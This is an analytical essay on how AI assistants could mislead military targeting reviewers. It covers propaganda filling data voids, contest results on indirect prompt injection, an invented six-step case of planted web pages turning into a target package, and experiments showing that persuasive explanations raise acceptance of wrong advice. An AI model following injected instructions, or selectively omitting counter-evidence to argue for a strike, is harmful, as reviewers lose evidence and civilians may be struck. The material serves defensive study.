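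The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between audits. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a research group, asked only about data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of answers. Repeating a claim is not always harmful, since an answer can name the source and add a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated one (about 34% of all its answers), and Claude did so in 28% (about 20% of all its answers).

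The evidence that Russian organisations want to influence chatbots is stronger than the evidence that they have succeeded. *РФ масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками* (InternetUA, 2026) reports on a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company's plans included imitations of Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. Alyukov and colleagues caution that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

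The data void explanation is much less reassuring for targeting staff than for ordinary users, who seldom ask about obscure claims, because targeting staff constantly ask narrow questions such as who holds a certain village today. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Asked eight times, Mistral gave eight different answers, from denial to unqualified confirmation. An adversary who knows which village matters can also publish the only content available about it, so deliberate planting and data voids can be parts of the same problem.

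### Embedded instructions

Models have become fairly good at ignoring commands hidden in documents, but they still follow some. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

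According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the second score means that 2.87% of attacks succeed, and each attempt is independent, an adversary who makes 24 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, and its test uses office tasks, not intelligence reports.

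The software around the model can limit the damage. An embedded instruction can't make an assistant send messages or move a drone if the assistant has no permission to do so. Cross recalls EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker could extract data without the user doing anything. Stricter permissions help against that kind of theft, but they do little for a reviewer when an instruction only makes the model omit a sentence from a summary, because the assistant is allowed to write the summary.

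Military analysts take the threat seriously, but their published work contains mostly arguments rather than measurements. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) warns that reliance on AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, warns that if the United States considers such attacks on others, it must expect similar attacks on its own intelligence and targeting models. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from IAPS, calls for research to make military decision tools more secure. None of these papers gives an error rate for a targeting assistant under attack.

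### Decoys, double agents and summaries

Armies planted false text to deceive one another long before language models existed, and human analysts have believed it. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to suggest that an army group in south-east England would land near Calais. A double agent known as Garbo also sent German intelligence written reports that he attributed to a network of invented informants.

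A decoy has to look real in photographs, and false radio traffic needs transmitters in plausible places. A fake web page costs almost nothing and can be copied hundreds of times. It is also weaker evidence, and an analyst who opens it can usually find reasons for doubt: the site is a week old, the article has no author, or five other sites use the same wording. The German officers who read Garbo's reports at least knew the reports came from him, though they were wrong to trust him.

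A summary can remove all those clues. Demos, a British think tank, studied 3,000 chatbot answers and found that 31% used claims from a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation without mentioning their source, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% openly refuted them. Answers that omit the source are a particular problem because a reviewer can't discount a source without knowing that it was used.

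### From a web page to a target package

In one version of the invented case of the vehicle beside the Velin grain depot, the vehicle is a crane lorry, and the enemy wants its opponents to bomb the depot and take the blame.

1. A new website posing as a local newspaper reports that rocket troops have occupied the depot and that its workers have gone home.
2. Two more sites copy the story.
3. A program that collects public material imports all three pages to the classified network. It stores the text in one field and the web address in another.
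4. An officer asks the assistant about the vehicle. Few people write about Velin, so the search returns all three pages, along with patrol report 417 and the detector's launcher label.
5. The assistant writes, "Local media and a patrol report indicate that rocket troops are using the depot."
6. Another request condenses this for the target package: "Multiple sources confirm rocket troops at the depot. No workers remain on site."

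The links all work, and the model has invented almost nothing. But the final version omits the age of the website, the copying, and the fact that the patrol spoke only to a lorry driver, who said "possibly". The story also lowers the estimate of civilian harm, which could matter more to the commander than the identity of the vehicle.

Copying can badly distort the probabilities. Suppose an honest local report is three times as likely to appear if the vehicle is a launcher. One such report would raise the probability from the detector's 82% to 93%, and three independent ones would raise it to 99%. But the enemy would have published this story whatever the vehicle was, so the three pages should leave the probability at 82%.

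Published accounts of the errors in the Iran war don't attribute any of them to planted text. This is limited reassurance, because a successful deception would at first look like an ordinary intelligence mistake, and the Pentagon has not released its full report on Minab.

### Source lists, provenance and a second sensor

Blocking known propaganda sites does not necessarily keep their claims out of an assistant's answers. GDI gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at ten in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have repeated the same stories, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking. A whitelist, which admits only approved sources, would also block newly created sites.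 However, it would exclude many local Telegram channels, which carry some of the earliest genuine reports of enemy movements.

Displaying the provenance of each piece of information (where it came from) keeps more of the evidence available. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, lists provenance as one possible basis for trust in targeting software. The display should come from the search software's own records, because a model's citations can be incomplete. GDI found that Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used. Models also differ in how often they add a warning. Among answers that repeated a contested claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. These figures don't measure whether a reviewer who sees the warning makes a better decision.

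Corroboration from a different type of sensor should be harder to defeat, although nobody seems to have published a measurement of its effect on planted text. If staff believe a false story 30% of the time and a decoy produces a convincing radar return 10% of the time, an adversary who needs both would succeed 3% of the time, provided the two are independent. They aren't independent if analysts use the story to interpret an ambiguous radar return, so it would help to have someone who hasn't read the story assess the radar data. A sensor can also check only part of a story. Radar may show that the vehicle at Velin is a crane, but not whether the depot's workers have gone home.

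## Experiments on how written explanations change people's reliance on advice

The officer at Velin who reads "Multiple sources confirm rocket troops at the depot" has to accept or reject that claim, which could be false because an adversary planted the story or because the model garbled a patrol report. Psychologists and computer scientists study this decision by giving people advice from a program, making some of the advice wrong, and varying the text that comes with it. Most participants are paid volunteers answering general-knowledge questions, and they differ from targeting staff in several ways. The results are easy to misread because average accuracy can rise even when people accept more bad advice.

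### A thousand recommendations

A hypothetical tool makes 1,000 strike recommendations, of which 900 are right. Reviewers who see only the recommendations accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. When the tool adds a paragraph of reasons, they accept 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Without prose | With prose |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
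| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 885 |
| Wrong targets as a share of all approved | 5.3% | 7.6% |

A decision counts as correct here if the reviewer accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. With written explanations, the share of correct decisions rises from 78% to 88.5%, but reviewers also approve 30 more wrong targets.

Average accuracy doesn't show this because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so it mostly reflects how readily reviewers approve recommendations. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 without reading them would score 90%, better than either group, but would approve all 100 wrong targets. If half of the recommendations were wrong, the same change in behaviour would lower average accuracy from 70% to 62.5%.

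Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates a person's readiness to say yes from the ability to tell good advice from bad. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the example, d′ is 1.09 without the prose and 1.12 with it. The reviewers have hardly improved at spotting bad recommendations and have mainly become readier to approve.

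The prose could still be worth including. Rejecting a right recommendation may leave a real launcher free to fire, and the prose prevents 135 such rejections while adding 30 wrong approvals. On these numbers, it does more good than harm if a wrong strike is less than 4.5 times as bad as a missed target. A commander might accept that ratio if the wrong strike would hit an empty lorry, but surely not if it would hit a school. A strike is also irreversible, whereas a reviewer can send a rejected file back for another look.

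### Explained and unexplained answers

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment that measured both kinds of acceptance. They showed 308 American adults a fictional assistant's answers to eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The participants didn't know that the assistant, named Theta, was right on four questions and wrong on four. Each answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three web links, or with both the explanation and the links.

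| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones when the answers were given on their own. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost five. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is the effect people usually hope explanations will have.

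The last column is evidence against the claim that written rationales invite questions. About two thirds of participants wanted to ask something after a wrong answer with no explanation, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with one. Participants seem to have treated the explanation as answering the question they would have asked.

Which format has the higher average accuracy depends on how often the tool is right. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, readers averaged about 53% accuracy with links alone and about 48% with explanations alone. If the same acceptance rates held for a tool that is right 90% of the time, readers would average 72% with explanations alone and 69% with links alone. A buyer comparing those averages would choose explanations, although readers given explanations would still accept 83% of the wrong answers, compared with 68% for readers given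 links.

An earlier experiment found a larger effect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool people. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second group also got ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a third got a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, and a fourth got both.

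| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, readers of the explanation scored 74% and readers of the paragraphs 73%, so the explanation appeared to save a minute and a half without reducing accuracy. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people with no help, who got 49% of those claims right. Readers also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they rarely noticed anything wrong.

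The fourth group saw prose with the source text attached, which is the format targeting assistants usually offer. These readers took the longest, and when ChatGPT was wrong they still did worse than readers who saw only the paragraphs. The percentages are rough because the groups were small and each person saw only about four wrong explanations. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is also long out of date.

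Researchers had seen the same pattern before chatbots became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. A program recommended an answer and gave a confidence score. Some participants also saw reasons, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or, for the logic questions, a sentence or two that a person had prepared.

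People working with the program did better than either people or the program alone on every task. On beer reviews, for example, they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the program. Showing reasons along with the confidence score did not significantly improve results any further on any task. For beer reviews and logic questions, reasons for the recommended answer helped when the program was right and hurt when it was wrong.

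On book reviews, however, the same kind of reasons raised accuracy by about 5% even when the program was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes and learned to rely on the program less. If so, an explanation is most useful to a reviewer who could have judged the case without it. A paragraph about the photograph may help an analyst who knows what a rocket launcher looks like, but the same analyst can't independently judge a paragraph about an intercepted message in a language they don't speak.

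### Longer answers and stated doubt

A model can make its answer more convincing just by writing more. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They scored the estimates by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and measuring how often the right one got the higher estimate. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

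People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities were therefore a fairly useful indication of when the models were wrong, but most of that information was missing from the explanations.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the answers. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, and the longest typically had 64 to 115 words. Participants were more confident in the longer answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring 0.54 with the longest and 0.57 with the shortest. A model that expands a two-line finding into a full paragraph could therefore make a reviewer more confident in it without adding any evidence.

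Participants rated answers that began with "I am not sure" as much less likely to be correct than answers that began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This finding fits the intelligence agencies' rule that analysts must state their uncertainty.

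The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Doubt is more useful to target reviewers, who can refuse the strike or ask for another photograph. But the study matched the wording to the model's internal probabilities after the model had answered. A model told to sound cautious may attach "I am not sure" to the wrong sentences.

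### How people catch a wrong explanation

Participants caught many wrong explanations because the text contradicted itself. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one of Theta's answers stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, contradictions accounted for about 41% of the cases in which people shown only an explanation correctly overruled it.

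This is only mildly reassuring for military users, because both experiments used models that are now old. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often within a paragraph, so reviewers will less often see the clue that ordinary readers use most.

Opening the sources is a better check, but most people don't do it. Of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' study, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Clicking increased the time per question from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

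Even people who clicked the links usually followed the wrong answer. The links were unusually helpful, because they led to real pages that were mostly accurate and would often have exposed Theta's mistake. But at Minab, a link would only have led back to the faulty record.

The participants couldn't question Theta, but in a smaller study Kim and colleagues let 16 people use ChatGPT freely. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people's final answers agreed with it in nine of them. They then tried the tasks again with a list of follow-up requests, such as asking the model to explain why it might be wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. The sample is tiny, but the results give little support to the hope that a reviewer will find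 mistakes by questioning the model that made them.

### Models that argue a case

The text in these experiments explained an answer, but a model can also write text that argues for an answer. Training a model on users' ratings, as Scale planned to do with Donovan, may encourage it to do so.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current models are when researchers tell them to persuade. They ran almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or a model for about 14 minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, the models moved opinions by 13 to 14 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9.

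The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters mostly because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

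Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt the other side had made things up. A target package with 40 factual statements contains about as many claims as one of the models' conversations.

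A policy question has no right answer, so these results can't show how often people accepted wrong advice. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models substantially changed belief in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the true side. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief, and telling the model to use only accurate claims greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy.

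Persuasive explanations can also correct mistakes. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, even when the model was not told to persuade them but could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments. The effect was much smaller when the model had to argue without evidence. A rationale that cited the playground markings at Minab might similarly have changed a reviewer's mind. Warning participants that the model would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, so labeling text as machine-written may offer reviewers little protection.

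Attempts at persuasion by chatbots can also have almost no effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbot treatments. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

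They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a long argument about policy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the persuasion measured in studies has not appeared outside them. Both arguments are more convincing for voters than for target reviewers, because a voter can end the chat while a reviewer's job is to read the whole case for the strike. The reviewer's task is therefore more like the open conversation than the covert remarks. Staff who use GenAI.mil for letters and summaries are probably closer to the eight-week group.

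Advice may change decisions less when it isn't meant to persuade. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people and real money. Some served as advisers, and the rest decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, one of these advisers or nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to raise money for Save the Children, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than after a neutral chat, while canvassers increased giving by less than 7 pence. The comparison between the studies is loose because the charities and sums differed, but it suggests that the instructions given to a drafting tool deserve as much scrutiny as the text it writes.

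Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the models' persuasive effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people they contacted again after five to ten months. The fading would matter in an election campaign but hardly at all in targeting, where a reviewer may approve a strike within minutes of reading the file.

### Simulated strikes and military cadets

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people defer to a machine when the imagined stakes are lethal. The researchers first reminded participants that a mistake could kill children. Participants then saw eight aerial images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it was enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered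 again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinion was random, although participants didn't know that.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People therefore gave up a judgment that was considerably better than chance for a worthless one, even though the robot had told them at the start that it could make mistakes. They were still somewhat selective. They kept their first answer more often when it was correct, and they were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Those who changed their minds had also been less confident initially.

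The robot never gave reasons for its opinion. In the online version, one robot only displayed its verdict in a text box, and people still reversed themselves 65.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. Defenders of written rationales could fairly point out that people still defer without them. When people are this unsure, a bare verdict may already cause most of the harm, and a written explanation would at least give them something to check.

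Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Almost anyone would doubt their own answer in a five-second memory test, whereas a target reviewer can usually look at the photograph again.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets, who took part for three months in command exercises with an adviser that helped with tasks such as validating targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They chose once on their own, again after written advice to minimise total deaths, and a third time after advice to minimise civilian deaths.

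After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original answer. Because the dilemma has no correct answer, none of these changes counts as a mistake. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. But the result gives no sign that cadets discount a machine's advice more than a person's, even on how many civilians may die.

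### From paid volunteers to targeting staff

Expertise is the best reason to expect trained staff to do better than the volunteers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, who mostly knew little about the questions. The volunteers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A weapons specialist should do much better when reading a plan to use an infrared sensor through cloud. But a target package also contains claims about matters such as who works at a grain depot, which the same specialist may know nothing about.

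Soldiers may also start out more sceptical, like the Israeli personnel in "Black Box Warfare". If they reject many good recommendations, written explanations could help them more than they could help volunteers who already agreed with most of Theta's advice. Explanations would help most if they increased acceptance mainly of correct recommendations, which didn't clearly happen in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues or Kim and colleagues.

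Other differences make the laboratory results look optimistic. Theta was wrong half the time. A tool that is right nine times out of ten gives staff far more reason to stop checking, so they may accept a larger share of its few mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also told participants after each answer whether it was correct. A target reviewer may wait weeks for a damage assessment, which may not show who was in the building.

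Responsibility could make officers rely on advice either less or more than volunteers in an experiment do. An officer who may have to answer for civilian deaths has a far stronger motive to check the advice than a volunteer earning $3.75 for 15 minutes. But the officer may also worry that a launcher left in place will later kill soldiers, and can readily cite the model's paragraph to justify approving the strike.

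Time pressure probably matters more. Si and colleagues set no time limit, and their participants took one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the original paragraphs. At those speeds, one reviewer would need about five hours to check a day's 300 targets with explanations and nearly 13 with the paragraphs. Target files are much longer than the study's claims, so the gap would be wider in practice, and hurried staff would be tempted to skip the original reports before anything else.

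## Experiments comparing prose with scores and track displays

Before language models, an officer without time to open the original reports usually looked at a track display. Track displays have misled people too. In the best-documented case, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

### USS Vincennes

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. The flight lasted seven minutes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the ship's data tapes show the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian identification code. The ship's crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending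 towards them.

The mistake began when an operator aimed the equipment that reads identification signals at the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The equipment picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced an F-14, and only one officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

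The displays made this hard to correct. The captain's large screens showed each aircraft as a symbol with its course and speed, but they could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on small readouts at individual consoles. One console operator kept reporting over the ship's voice circuit that the airliner was losing height. The readout at that console would have shown it climbing, and it was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. The captain's main adviser on air defence repeated the operator's claim without checking the nearest readout, and the captain usually relied on what the operators said instead of consulting a readout.

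The inquiry consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit an expected story. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the captain might not have fired if the ship's computer had been the only source of information. Among the senior officers who reviewed the report, General George Crist of Central Command thought the false altitude might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because the aircraft was also heading straight for the ship and not responding to radio warnings.

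A later Navy account, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, explains the altitude report differently. In this account, the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, but the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet, so the answer, "descending", was true of the jet. Fogarty's inquiry had found no such mix-up. If the later account is right, the display system misled the crew more directly than Fogarty thought.

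The accident doesn't strongly support either side of the argument about prose. The display showed the most useful fact as a small number that nobody senior read, while the captain heard the false claim in spoken sentences that fitted a story. An assistant might have prevented the shooting by writing "the aircraft is climbing through 12,000 feet", but if it had accepted the crew's identification, it might have written a more polished account of an F-14 attack.

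Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe also wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### A panel for evidence on both sides

The Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to two opposite mistakes. The Vincennes fired at an airliner, whereas in 1987 the commander of USS Stark held fire against an aircraft that then attacked the ship. A display that only made officers quicker or slower to shoot would have reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other.

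Identifying an aircraft is difficult partly because most facts about it fit several explanations. Hutchins and colleagues explain that officers generally treated aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and those below 10,000 feet as more suspicious, but many aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was in that middle range when the missiles hit it, so even a correct altitude would not have shown what it was, and the fact that it was climbing was more informative.

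Experienced officers tested on the existing displays made errors much like those on the Vincennes. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information.

The researchers therefore designed a new set of panels. One plotted an aircraft's past altitude and range so that officers didn't have to remember them. Another showed the actions that the ship's orders required and when to take them. A panel called "basis for assessment" is the closest precedent for a machine-written rationale. The software classed each aircraft as a threat, a non-threat or unknown, and this panel listed the evidence for and against that assessment, along with the assumptions an officer would have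 to make to accept it. Officers could then see the same information for the alternative assessments.

For the invented vehicle beside the Velin grain depot, such a panel might contain:

| | Rocket launcher | Crane lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Detector label with score 0.82; a driver's "possibly a rocket launcher" | Parked at a depot that handles heavy loads |
| Evidence against | No radio signal from a rocket unit | Detector label; driver's remark |
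| Assumptions | The unit is keeping radio silence | The detector and the driver both made a mistake |

The reviewer can see at once that nobody has heard from the unit, and that checking for radio traffic or taking a closer photograph would help. A paragraph could include the same information, but a model that has recommended a strike may well omit what is in the second column.

The TADMUS panel also displayed the data that the software had used for its assessment, so the reasons it showed were necessarily the real ones, whereas a language model's stated reasons may not be. However, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison note in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the panel assumes a fixed list of possible conclusions. A language model could suggest an explanation outside that list.

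Hutchins and colleagues distinguish "command" displays, which tell people what to do, from "status" displays, which show them why. They cite earlier research in which people understood the state of a system more accurately with status displays. Officers who tried early versions of the TADMUS software wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire. A paragraph ending in "we recommend a strike" contains a command and reasons for it, but the reader has to open the links to see the raw data.

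### Eight Navy teams

The main experiment used eight expert teams and focused mainly on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios in a simulator, all with many ambiguous contacts. The teams had the new panels alongside the standard display in two scenarios and only the standard display in the other two.

Teams with the panels identified significantly more of the contacts that five independent experts considered critical, early and midway through a scenario. Towards the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the panels were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They spent less time telling one another basic sensor readings and asked fewer questions to clarify details such as speed and altitude.

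The results are good for officers who had used the panels only briefly, but don't show that written reasons helped. Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so the altitude plot may have produced most of the gain. The software also gave teams more information than the standard display and laid it out differently.

The measured improvement in defensive action is more relevant to the Stark's mistake than to the Vincennes'. The evidence on the risk of shooting at a friendly or neutral aircraft consists of officers' opinions. They rated the "basis for assessment" panel highly as a way to avoid such attacks, but there is no published count of neutral aircraft wrongly engaged in the experiment.

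Officers looked most often at the panels that summarised an aircraft's data, plotted its path or listed the next actions, and they rated the mostly textual panels as harder to use. They found the list of evidence most helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. These preferences may reflect how officers assess situations. In an earlier analysis, 87% of their exchanges of information during assessment involved matching the situation to a familiar pattern, and only 12% involved building an explanation.

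In ship defence, written reasons seem most useful for a minority of hard cases. The share of such cases is probably larger in planned targeting, where a reviewer may have days and often has to judge what a building is for, which can't be determined from patterns of speed and altitude.

### Jurors and their stories

The idea for the evidence panel came from research on juries by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. Jurors hear evidence in a jumbled order and with many gaps. According to Hastie and Pennington, in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), they arrange it into a story, fill the gaps with their own inferences, and base the verdict on that story instead of on the original evidence. Their confidence depends on:

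- coverage, or how much of the evidence the story explains;
- coherence, meaning that the story has no contradictions, fits what usually happens and has no missing parts, such as a motive;
- uniqueness, or the absence of another story that is just as coherent.

A machine-written rationale can do well on all of these and still be wrong. If the model chose which reports to mention, its story will cover them, and the reader can't see whether an omitted report fits. In the invented paragraph about Velin, the claim that the battery intends to fire on the river crossing makes the story feel complete because it supplies a motive, but it is probably the claim with the weakest support. When only one account is presented, the reader also has no alternative to compare it with. The TADMUS panel addressed this last problem by displaying the alternatives.

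In one of Pennington and Hastie's experiments, people read 119 statements of evidence from a murder trial, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember statements that had never appeared but followed from that story, according to OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011). People who voted not guilty made the same kind of mistake with the defence's story. A reviewer who has read a persuasive target file may similarly remember an eyewitness report of the launcher that was not in the file.

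Their second experiment changed only the order of the evidence. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of the story and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% of participants voted guilty. When the researchers swapped the two orders, 31% did. A language model makes the same kind of rearrangement whenever it turns scattered reports into a narrative. In later experiments, people who judged the case only at the end reasoned by story, while those who gave a judgment after each block of evidence adjusted their opinion step by step.

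Stories also have advantages. They help people understand a mass of evidence, and a detailed story gives a critic more to attack. At the Simpson trial, the prosecution committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation, and the defence benefited from finding many small inconsistencies in it. But the detail helps a reviewer only if they look for inconsistencies, as the defence lawyers did.

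### Three claims at 80%

Adding detail to a claim cannot make it more probable, but it often makes it seem so. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 at a forecasting conference, where most of their 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the second scenario cannot be more likely than the first.

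Each analyst saw only one version, so none could notice the inconsistency. A target reviewer is usually in the same position, because the assistant produces a single paragraph without the bare claim to compare it with.

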